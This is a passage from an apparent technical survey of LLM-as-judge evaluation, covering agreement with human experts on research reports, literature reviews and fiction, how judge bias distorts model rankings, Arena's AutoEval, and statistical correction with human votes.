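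A judge can also miss that a long answer doesn't address the question. In one case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a feature that Anthropic had recently released. The report was about 14,000 tokens long but mostly described a different feature, the streaming of replies in Anthropic's Messages API. The judge, Qwen3-Max, treated the two features as the same and gave the report 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37. Qwen3-Max may have lacked information about the newer feature. If so, reading the report more carefully would not have helped, but a page of Anthropic's documentation might have.

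### Research reports judged by experts

In a study from March 2026, Hwang and colleagues looked more closely at why judges and experts disagree about research reports. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 real questions about computer science, half of them for development and half for testing. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, doesn't compare reports. It gives each report four scores:

- answer recall, the share of necessary points that the report covers
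- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The report with the higher average wins, unless the two averages are close enough to count as a tie. For the citation scores, the judge gets excerpts from the cited papers if the system that wrote the report provides them.

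Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. In each task, an expert read three reports on the same question and ranked them with gold, silver and bronze medals. Each task took 45 to 50 minutes. The reports came from six systems. Each ranking gives three pairs, so the 200 questions gave 600 pairs, and two experts judged every pair.

The benchmark's scores agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, while two experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. When the two experts agreed, the scores matched their verdict on 62.4% of pairs. The scores' rank correlation with the experts was 0.25 on single questions and 0.40 across whole systems.

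One system, Elicit, caused much of the disagreement. The benchmark ranked it second of six, and the experts ranked it fifth. Excluding its reports raised agreement from 51.6% to 58.9%. Hwang and colleagues had put all reports into a common format, and they suspect this made Elicit's harder to read.

Changing the judge model made little difference. When the analysis was repeated with other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. Claude did best, and did better without reasoning (57.1%) than with it (53.3%).

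#### Near-experts and deep experts

In two smaller tests, the experts also rated the reports on the benchmark's own four criteria. In the first, they were "near-experts" who picked questions in or near their field. In the second, they were "deep experts" who wrote questions about their own current or past research. The benchmark's overall scores matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' preferences on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge can stand in for a researcher with general knowledge of a field, but not for a specialist.

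It is plausible that the judge agrees less often with deep experts than with near-experts, but the evidence is weak. The tests had only 60 and 75 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of 11 or 12 points. The two tests also used different questions, and the researchers had to replace Elicit in the second. That replacement should have raised agreement with the deep experts, which makes the lower figure slightly more convincing. The pattern reversed on relevance, where the judge agreed with deep experts 54.7% of the time and with near-experts 43.3% of the time.

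The researchers then showed the experts 151 passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasons when available. Both near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to accept the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Like the labelers who read GPT-4's explanations in 2023, the experts saw arguments only for the judge's verdict, but the result suggests that many of these disagreements were not clear mistakes by the judge.

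The experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims. A single formula that weights all four scores equally can't match both experts' preferences.

The judge agreed with people much more often when both were asked the same question. Its score for answer recall matched near-experts' overall preference on 25.0% of pairs, but matched their rating of coverage on 58.3%. A low match with overall preference therefore doesn't show that a judge measures a particular quality badly.

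#### Other benchmarks of research reports

Hwang and colleagues collected comparable figures for five other benchmarks that test systems on research questions: ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench, OpenScholar, DeepResearch-ReportEval and DeepResearchGym.

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
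| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | not reported | 61.1% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa of 0.87 | kappa of 0.72 |

Judges can do well on some long reports. They came close to human agreement on two of the benchmarks but fell 18 points short of it on OpenScholar, which, like SciArena, covers scientific literature. The studies used different rules for ties, so small differences between rows mean little.

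The choice of systems affects these figures too. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their results for subsets of the six systems. The two best systems were Ai2's literature assistant and a small model trained on question-and-answer pairs from Ai2's live service. The most different pair was Ai2's assistant and Perplexity, which the experts ranked last.

| Systems included | Two experts agree | Judge and experts agree |
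|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same judge, with the same prompt and the same kind of report, can therefore score 43% or 84%. If the researchers drew the pairs of systems evenly, each pair met in only about 40 comparisons, but a 41-point difference is still far too large to be chance.

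### Literature reviews by people and machines

Zhao, Chen and colleagues made the benchmark LitReviewBench from the expert votes in LitReview Arena. They had Qwen3-235B judge 500 pairs of literature reviews on the same five criteria the experts used. When the experts' verdict was "tie" or "both bad", the judge got half credit whatever it chose.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Two experts | Two judges |
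|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

Zhao, Chen and colleagues argue that differences in taste can't explain the judge's score of 60.6% on overall utility, because experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time. This is a fair argument, but the 86.1% is uncertain. All five figures for expert agreement are multiples of 1/36, which suggests they come from as few as 36 comparisons. The margin of error would then be about 11 points. Even at the bottom of that range, experts agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them.

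On support for claims and on research suggestions, by contrast, the judge did about as well as a second expert. The paper says that experts agreed more than judges did on structure and research suggestions, but its table shows the opposite.

Much of the shortfall on overall utility may come from the judge's bias against human-written reviews. Experts rated these reviews highest, at 1,669 points, ahead of GPT-5.2's at 1,449. The judge, Qwen3-235B, gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 points and the human reviews 310. In about 30% of the experts' judgments, they compared a human review with a machine's and clearly preferred one; they chose the machine's in 23% of those cases. If the 500 pairs had the same mix and the judge always chose the machine's review over the human's, it would need to be right on about 77% of the other pairs to reach 60.6%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because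 the judge rated the human reviews above those of two models and so must have chosen some of them. Even so, the judge may be fairly good at comparing machine reviews with each other.

The result also depends on the judge. Zhao, Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that, with the same plain prompt, the rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of systems was 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They don't give the two stronger judges' accuracy on single pairs, but current models would probably score higher than 60.6%.

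Showing the judge examples of expert verdicts helped, although rubrics often hadn't. The judge saw up to three earlier comparisons with a similar structure, three on similar topics, and three research suggestions from human-written reviews. This raised Qwen3-235B's correlation on overall utility from 0.47 to 0.79, while the same number of randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.63. Some of the benefit may come from showing the judge that experts often prefer the human text.

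### Creative writing

Creative writing is a harder test in one respect, because two stories may differ only in how much people enjoy them. WritingPreferenceBench is meant to isolate this difference. It excludes texts with objective defects and pairs texts of similar length. Professional evaluators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and the benchmark includes only pairs with a gap of at least one point. At least two of three evaluators also had to prefer the same text, but this is a weak requirement, since two of any three people will agree on a choice between two options unless someone calls a tie.

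*Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9% accuracy and reward models averaged 58.2%. A model's reasoning ability had almost no correlation with its accuracy as a judge (0.08). Chen and colleagues tested eight judges on part of the same benchmark. Those judges averaged 57.7%, slightly better than the 14 prompted judges. The best of the eight was Qwen3-32B with reasoning, at 63.9%, while GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%.

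Judges do much better on stories from Reddit. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 2,480 pairs with known human preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best prompted judge, at 73%, and reward models trained on similar pairs reached 78%. The material probably explains much of the difference from WritingPreferenceBench. Stories posted online vary widely in skill, and LitBench wasn't limited to pairs of equally polished texts. Judges that score low on WritingPreferenceBench may therefore still be able to tell a good story from a bad one.

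The preference for machine text also appears in fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a model score stories on 11 aspects of creativity without telling them who wrote each one. People found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality, and scored the machine stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. The model judge strongly favored the machine stories.

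### What explains the low scores

Judges' low scores on long answers could come from differences in taste, close contests, lack of expertise, or lack of access to sources. If taste were the main cause, people would disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the judge. That is roughly true on ScholarQA-CS2, where experts agreed with each other only 3.4 points more often than with the judge. The pattern doesn't hold on SciArena, where people agree with each other about as often as on MT-Bench but judges do far worse.

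The evidence is clearest for the effect of close contests, because Hwang and colleagues varied only the systems being compared. Agreement between experts was 18 points lower for the closest pair of systems than for the most different pair, and the judge's agreement with the experts was 40 points lower. Close contests may also explain part of the gap between SciArena-Eval and MT-Bench, because MT-Bench had many one-sided contests. Researchers could use the published SciArena votes to check this, sorting the test items by the difference between the two models' ratings, as Zheng and colleagues did with win rates in 2023.

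The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of expertise is the main limit on judges. Some verdicts do depend on specialist knowledge. In LitReview Arena, an expert marked down a review of the brain's dopamine system because it failed to mention that the field has no unified account of how it works. A judge would have to know this to notice the omission. But if knowledge were the main limit, more capable models should do clearly better, as they do on JudgeBench. Instead, GPT-5 did no better than o3 on SciArena-Eval, and all the judges scored about the same on ScholarQA-CS2.

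Access to sources helps a judge a great deal when the sources settle the question, as the 27-point gain on VerifyBench shows, but less when the judge still has to interpret them. In another test by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers and the judge checked the same 80 claims against the same excerpts. The judge and the researchers agreed on whether a claim had full support 69% of the time, and on whether a citation supported its claim 75% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. A judge given the sources would therefore catch some false citations but not all.

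SciArena's judges may have scored low because, unlike its voters, they could not open the cited papers. Running o3 on the same 2,000 items with the 30 retrieved passages in the prompt would test this. If its accuracy rose mainly on items where an answer misreports a paper, lack of access would be the likely cause. If its accuracy hardly changed, the judge more likely has trouble deciding which of two sound answers is more useful to the person who asked.

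## From single verdicts to rankings of models

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot usually cares which is better overall, not which answered a single question better. Researchers therefore distinguish item-level agreement, on single pairs of answers, from system-level agreement, on the ranking of whole models.

A judge can do badly on individual items and still rank systems fairly well. Lushtaku and colleagues tested ten judge setups on the 20 most-voted models in a set of Chatbot Arena data, using 100 English questions per model. The judges' kappa with the voters ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, little better than chance, but the rank correlation between their rankings and the human one ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 20 models, and one judge's correlation of 0.69 has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.92. On ScholarQA-CS2 the improvement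 was smaller, from 0.25 on single questions to 0.40 across systems.

### Errors that fall evenly

Whether a weak judge can produce a sound ranking depends on where its errors fall. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in a share $w$ of pairs, and the judge is right with the same probability $a$ whichever model they preferred. The judge then picks X when people chose X and it is right, or when people chose Y and it is wrong:

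$$P(\text{judge picks } X) = aw + (1-a)(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as the judge's accuracy $a$ is above one half, the better model still ranks higher, but its lead is multiplied by $2a-1$. At an accuracy of 65%, about what o3 achieved on SciArena-Eval, this factor is 0.3, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 53%.

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. The true lead is 10 points over an even split, and 96 human votes bring the 95% margin of error down to that size. The judge's verdicts show a lead of only 3 points, and bringing the margin down to 3 points takes roughly 1,070 verdicts, about 11 times as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead, both numbers would have to double.

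The extra verdicts are affordable. In Han and Kim (2026), *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, at least 50,000 verdicts cost about $157. At that rate, judging 1,070 comparisons in both orders would cost less than $7.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, simulated a judge of this kind on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. When they scored models against the judge's answers, the ranking was still almost exactly right.

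### Errors that favor one model

If a judge errs more often in favor of one model than the other, its errors don't average out and can reverse the ranking. Suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's in 450 of 1,000 pairs, so Y is the better model. The judge picks X in 80% of those 450 pairs, which is 360, and in 50% of the other 550, which is 275. This gives X a win rate of 63.5% and ranks it above Y. The judge agrees with people on the 360 pairs where both chose X and the 275 where both chose Y, so its accuracy is also 63.5%.

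| | Judge with even errors | Judge with uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Picks X when people prefer X | 63.5% | 80% |
| Picks X when people prefer Y | 36.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Reported win rate of X (true rate 45%) | 48.7% | 63.5% |

A judge benchmark that reports only accuracy would give these two judges the same score. More verdicts would make it clearer from the first judge's results that Y is better, but would only make the second judge's wrong result look more certain.

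The judge inflates X's reported win rate by the wins it wrongly gives X minus the wins it wrongly takes away, which here is 27.5 points minus 9, or 18.5. Dorner and colleagues call this difference the judge bias and show that accuracy puts only a loose limit on it. A judge with accuracy $r$ can be off by as much as $1-r$ in either direction, so without further assumptions it can be trusted to rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. That is 70 points at an accuracy of 65% and 30 points at 85%. Separating models a point or two apart would take an accuracy above 99%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the errors help one model and hurt the other. If the bias were the same for every model, it wouldn't affect the ranking.

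A judge can reverse a ranking even if it has no bias toward any particular model. When a yes-or-no test is marked with the judge's own answers, a model gains a mark for repeating one of the judge's mistakes and loses a mark for avoiding it. If all the models get right everything that the judge does, and differ only in how many of its mistakes they avoid, the best model comes last. Dorner and colleagues show a milder version of this on MMLU. When they used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the test, as the key, the ten best models were ranked badly out of order. This problem is most likely when the models are better than the judge, as new models often are.

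Uneven errors can also help a judge rank models. If people prefer model X's answer in 60% of pairs and a judge picks it every time, the judge is only 60% accurate, but it identifies the better model after very few comparisons. It also greatly exaggerates X's lead. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) studied 48 judges as rankers of models and found that some widen the gap between strong and weak models, a trait the paper calls decisiveness. It also found that some judges are biased for or against particular models, which a test on single items doesn't reveal if it ignores which model wrote each answer.

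According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a judge that treats every model alike gives enough information to recover the ranking when answers are simply good or bad, but not when scores have three or more levels. Suppose a judge gives average scores of 0, 0.2 and 2 to answers whose true scores are 0, 1 and 2. A model whose answers all deserve a 1 gets an average of 0.2. A model that deserves a 2 on 40% of its answers and a 0 on the rest gets 0.8, so the judge ranks it higher, even though its true average is also 0.8 and the first model's is 1.

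### Five judges on the same votes

Han and Kim measured how uneven the errors of current judges are. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between April and July 2025 on nine models, and had five judges compare the same answers in both orders. When a judge's choice changed with the order, they recorded a tie. They registered their hypotheses in advance, including one that the judges' rankings would closely match the human ranking despite low agreement on single pairs.

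The comparison of rankings uses Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models form 36 pairs. The last column of the table shows the win rate a judge gave Anthropic's models minus the win rate the voters gave them, in percentage points.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the wrong order | Bias toward Anthropic's models |
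|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | +24.5 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | – |

The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold Han and Kim had set, so the hypothesis failed. A majority vote of all five judges did worse than the best two.

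The last column helps to explain the ranking errors. Voters put Anthropic's three models in the last three places. Haiku and Flash-Lite rated those models even lower than voters did, which exaggerated the human ranking but changed the order little. The other three judges rated them higher, which moved them up. Opus and Sonnet, for instance, put Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters put it seventh. Haiku and Flash-Lite may therefore have done well partly because of which models were in the study, and might have done worse if voters had put Anthropic's models first.

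More verdicts didn't correct these biases. On 23 pairs of models, people preferred one model at least 60% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified the preferred model on 22 of these pairs with 25 verdicts, while doing so with human votes took a sample of 50 or more on eight of them. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to identify it reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts per pair).

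Repeating a comparison with a judge from another company helped only when the first judge was bad. Luna reached a statistically clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, and seven of those conclusions were right. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on the same one. A developer who sees two judges agree can't tell which of these situations applies.

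The study is limited because it compared rankings of only nine models and ran Luna with reasoning turned off, which may explain Luna's poor result. But *CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that the choice of judge can change which model ranks first. On MT-Bench, five judges put three different models in first place. The choice mattered less on MindEval, where four of the five judges produced the same ranking.

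### Arena's AutoEval

A judge trained on the kind of votes it has to predict should make fewer errors that favor one model. Arena added such a judge, AutoEval, to its leaderboards on July 30, 2026, to score new models before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval is a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes.

To rate a new model, Arena samples recent contests and replaces one of the two answers in each with the new model's answer to the same question. The reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into the probability that a voter would prefer the new model. Arena adds these probabilities, as fractional votes, to the human votes on the other models and calculates the ranking as usual. This takes under an hour, while collecting human votes takes days. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted to check it.

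The reward model predicts votes 8 to 10% more accurately than the prompted judges Arena compared it with, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 3. Arena doesn't give the accuracies or say whether the difference is in percent or percentage points. If the prompted judges were right on 65% of votes, the reward model would be right on 70% to 75% and still wrong on at least a quarter.

To test the rankings, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score the models released afterwards. The rank correlation with the scores from live votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell within the live scores' margins of error. In a test with more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. If the 90% figure includes the pairs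 more than 15 points apart, accuracy on pairs 10 to 15 points apart must be lower than the overall rate.

Ten points is a small lead. On a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 10-point lead means odds of $10^{10/400}$, or about 1.06 to 1, which is a win rate of 51.4%. A 15-point lead means a win rate of 52.2%. The ratings that Lushtaku and colleagues produced with a prompted judge were off by an average of 54 points, enough to make an even contest look like a 58% win rate for one side.

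When two models are less than 10 rating points apart, AutoEval is no longer dependable, but votes don't help much either. A 10-point lead is a win rate of 51.4%, and telling that from an even split takes about 4,600 direct votes. A 5-point lead is a win rate of 50.7% and would take about 18,500. According to Arena, live votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other.

AutoEval continually needs new votes to stay accurate, because voters' expectations change and the differences between models become subtler as obvious failures disappear. It also reproduces the voters' weaknesses, so if they reward confident false answers, a reward model trained on their votes will learn to do the same.

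### Models that are close together

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Progress Illusion* that a benchmark can correlate well with human votes overall but perform poorly on similar models. They studied automatic benchmarks that developers use in place of human votes. In the best known, AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. According to Xu and colleagues, over 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, a family of training methods, reported no results from other evaluators.

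Xu and colleagues compared the rankings from eight such benchmarks with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of May 2024. They first calculated Kendall's tau over all pairs of models, as is usual, and then over only those pairs whose benchmark scores were within 10, 5 or 2 points of each other, because papers typically report improvements of about 2 points. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
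|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.87 means that the benchmark and the arena put about 93% of model pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.20 means that they do so for 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A 2-point gain on AlpacaEval is therefore little evidence that people would prefer the new model.

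Part of the problem may be the single baseline. If it is much stronger than two models, it beats both almost every time, and their win rates are too close to zero to tell them apart. To measure this effect without a judge, Xu and colleagues used 55,000 human votes to rank 64 models by their results against one baseline at a time. Across ten baselines, the tau with the official ranking ranged from 0.40, for the baseline that AlpacaEval uses, to 0.58. Some of the disagreement is sampling error, since even AlpacaEval's baseline, which had the most votes, had only about 117 for each possible opponent.

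Averaging results across three baselines seemed to help on WildBench. For pairs of models within 2 points of each other, tau was between −0.43 and 0 with each baseline alone and 0.46 with the average. But the published scores contain only 11 such pairs, eight of them in the same order as on the arena, so the 0.46 could easily be luck. When Xu and colleagues mixed baselines on AlpacaEval without increasing the number of comparisons, the results didn't consistently improve.

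These findings are compatible with AutoEval's correlation of 0.98. AlpacaEval also had a reported rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, yet it failed on close pairs. When models range from very weak to very strong, most pairs are easy, so a judge can reach a high correlation by getting nearly all of those right and guessing on the rest. AutoEval's results follow this pattern: its accuracy is perfect for models more than 15 points apart and lower for closer ones.

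Even so, AutoEval seems to detect much smaller differences than AlpacaEval. Yi-34B-Chat and Qwen2-72B-Instruct had almost the same win rate on AlpacaEval (29.7% and 29.9%), but Qwen was 76 points ahead on the arena, so people would prefer its answers about 61% of the time. AutoEval would very probably rank such a pair correctly, because it has learned from the voters whose choices it predicts, uses their questions, and compares each new model with many opponents.

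The two studies also define closeness differently. Arena sorted pairs of models by the difference in their live scores, while Xu and colleagues used the difference in their benchmark scores. The second method is more useful to a developer with a new model, who has only the automatic score. Arena doesn't report how often the order is right among models whose AutoEval scores are close. Such a figure would understate any judge's accuracy, because the arena's own order is uncertain for models a few points apart.

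### Correcting a judge with human labels

Developers who can collect some human votes can use them to measure a judge's bias and remove it. In the earlier example, the judge chose X 63.5% of the time. Suppose people vote on a random sample of the same pairs and choose X in 45% of them, while the judge chooses X in 63.5% of that sample. The judge then overstates X's win rate by 18.5 points, and subtracting this from its win rate on all the pairs corrects the estimate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The developer has to repeat it for every new model, because the bias may differ.

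Subtracting the measured bias removes the bias but can add noise, because the measurement comes from a limited sample and, with a weak judge, varies a lot from sample to sample. For this judge, even with unlimited verdicts, the corrected win rate would need about 34% more human votes to be as precise as a plain average of the human votes, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

The solution is to take a weighted average of the corrected win rate and the win rate from human votes alone. In the example, the best weight on the corrected rate is about one third. With the best weight, the average is never less precise than the human win rate alone. If the judge's verdicts are unlimited, the share of human votes saved is $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the verdicts and the votes.

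For a judge with even errors and two equally matched models, $\rho^2$ is $(2a-1)^2$. At 65% accuracy that is 9%, so 910 human votes plus unlimited verdicts are worth as much as 1,000 human votes alone. The judge with uneven errors would save about 10% of the human votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model matched 68.3% of 39,716 arena votes without ties, which would save 13%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, or a kappa of about 0.6. A judge at that level makes a human sample worth about 1.5 times its size, which saves a third of the votes.

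| Judge's accuracy | Human votes saved | A judge at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | |
| 65% | 9% | o3 on SciArena-Eval |
| 68% | 13% | the judge of 39,716 arena votes |
| 80% | 36% | one with a kappa of 0.6 |
| 85% | 49% | GPT-4 on MT-Bench, without ties |

Another method measures how often the judge is right when people prefer X ($q_1$) and when they prefer Y ($q_0$), as described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If the judge reports a win rate of $r$, the true rate is

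$$w = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.635 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.135 / 0.3, or 45%. The small denominator magnifies errors. If the human sample gave a $q_0$ of 47% instead of 50%, the estimate would fall from 45% to 39%.

Small samples also limit how much correction can help. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested corrections on arena contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. It treated a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair, as known. A win rate based on so few votes has a 90% margin of error of about 12 or 13 points. A judge with 65% accuracy, equally likely to err in either direction, would reduce that margin by only about half a point.

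### The limit on what correction can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, correction can save at most half the human labels. The proof assumes that people and the judge both score each answer 0 or 1, and that people score a random sample of the answers. The correction must be right on average whatever the judge's errors are, and may use only the scores, not the text of the questions. The judge must also agree with the human scores at least half the time, but no more often than the assessed model earns a 1.

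The proof begins with the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. Dorner and colleagues calculated the bound for this setting and found that the weighted correction described above reaches it. No other unbiased method can therefore save more than a fraction $\rho^2$ of the labels.

It remains to show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half. Let $b$ be the model's average human score, and let $c$ be the probability that an answer deserves a 1, given the judge's verdict on it. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in human scores that $c$ explains:

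$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{E[c(1-c)]}{b(1-b)}$$

Now suppose someone guesses each human score by drawing a 1 with probability $c$. The guess is wrong with probability $2c(1-c)$, so its average error rate $e$ is $2E[c(1-c)]$. Dorner and colleagues show separately that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, neither is this guess. Its error rate is then at least the model's own, $1-b$, and

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e}{2b(1-b)} \le 1 - \frac{1}{2b} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

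The last step holds because $b$ can't exceed 1. The limit approaches one half only for a nearly perfect model. For a model that scores 80%, correction can save at most 37.5%.

The theorem applies most naturally to tests with right answers, where the judge and the model answer the same questions, and is less relevant to preference votes. If a model wins 60% of its contests and the judge is 65% accurate, the judge counts as more accurate than the model, so the theorem's condition fails. A more general version of the theorem allows savings of up to 56% in this case. But the judge's actual $\rho^2$ is only about 9%, so its low accuracy keeps the savings far below that limit.

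Dorner and colleagues usually measured savings well below half. On MMLU, leading models used as judges saved more than half only when assessing Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to half for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even the strongest model tested saved less than half when judging the weakest. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues also note that in earlier studies, correction rarely made a human sample worth more than 1.5 times its size.

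Dorner and colleagues mention getting around the limit on tasks where judging is much easier than answering, or where there is enough data to train a specialized judge. Arena's reward model, with its millions of votes, is an example of the second. Developers can also choose which comparisons to send to people instead of sampling at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a judge in this way, so that it can ask people about expensive comparisons less often. But it also proves that if the chance of asking people about a given pair of models falls toward zero, the estimated win rate gains precision more slowly than usual as data accumulate. The only exception would be a judge that predicted every vote.

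## Training judges on votes and models on judges

A developer can train a judge on votes instead of only prompting it, as Arena did for AutoEval. Many developers then use a judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the answers. The model learns to write whatever the judge rewards, so an error in the judge distorts the model's answers as well as the leaderboard.

### How a reward model learns from votes

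Training adjusts a reward model's scores so that, by the Bradley–Terry formula, the recorded votes become as probable as possible. If $r_w$ is the score of the answer the voter chose and $r_l$ the score of the other, the loss for that vote is

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the actual vote a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. After each batch of votes, training changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the average loss. Votes that the model got badly wrong change the parameters much more than votes it predicted confidently.

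Disagreement among voters limits what training on votes can achieve. If 70 of 100 voters prefer answer A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance, which takes a lead of $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. A larger lead would increase the loss on the 30 votes for B by more than it reduced the loss on the 70 votes for A. Training can therefore teach a judge how large a majority is likely to be, but it can't raise the judge above the agreement ceiling. SciArena has only one vote on most pairs, so a model trained on its votes would have to infer the split from similar pairs. If it trained too long on the same votes, it would begin to memorize them and get worse at predicting new ones.

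### A small judge trained on votes about advertising

*LLMAdBench* also used people's votes on ad placement to train a judge. For each pair of versions, people had answered six questions, such as which one reads more smoothly, and could call a tie. The judge, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, was trained on about four-fifths of the conversations and tested on the rest. The training method was direct preference optimization, which needs no separate scores. It raises the probability that the model writes the preferred text, in this case a verdict, relative to the rejected one.

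| Judge | Accuracy, labeled ads | Accuracy, unlabeled ads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |
| Best of eight prompted judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |

Each single judge's figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the trained model's lead is real. But its lead over GPT-5.4, the best prompted judge on unlabeled ads, comes entirely from ties. The published results imply that people called a tie on about one in six comparisons of unlabeled ads. GPT-5.4 recognized 3% of those ties and the trained model 53%. When people preferred one version, GPT-5.4 picked it about 60% of the time and the trained model about 56%. The pattern on labeled ads is similar but weaker.

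The small model seems to have learned more about when people are indifferent than about which version they prefer. That is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change matters, but it would not help on a benchmark without ties, such as SciArena-Eval. Still, when people did have a preference, the trained model matched it four or five points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best prompted judge on labeled ads.

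### Judges trained for scientific writing

Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained two judges, SciRM and SciRM-Ref, with 7 billion parameters each. They call both reward models, but each writes an explanation before its score, as a prompted judge does. The prompt contains the criteria and an example for every possible score, so a user can change the criteria without retraining.

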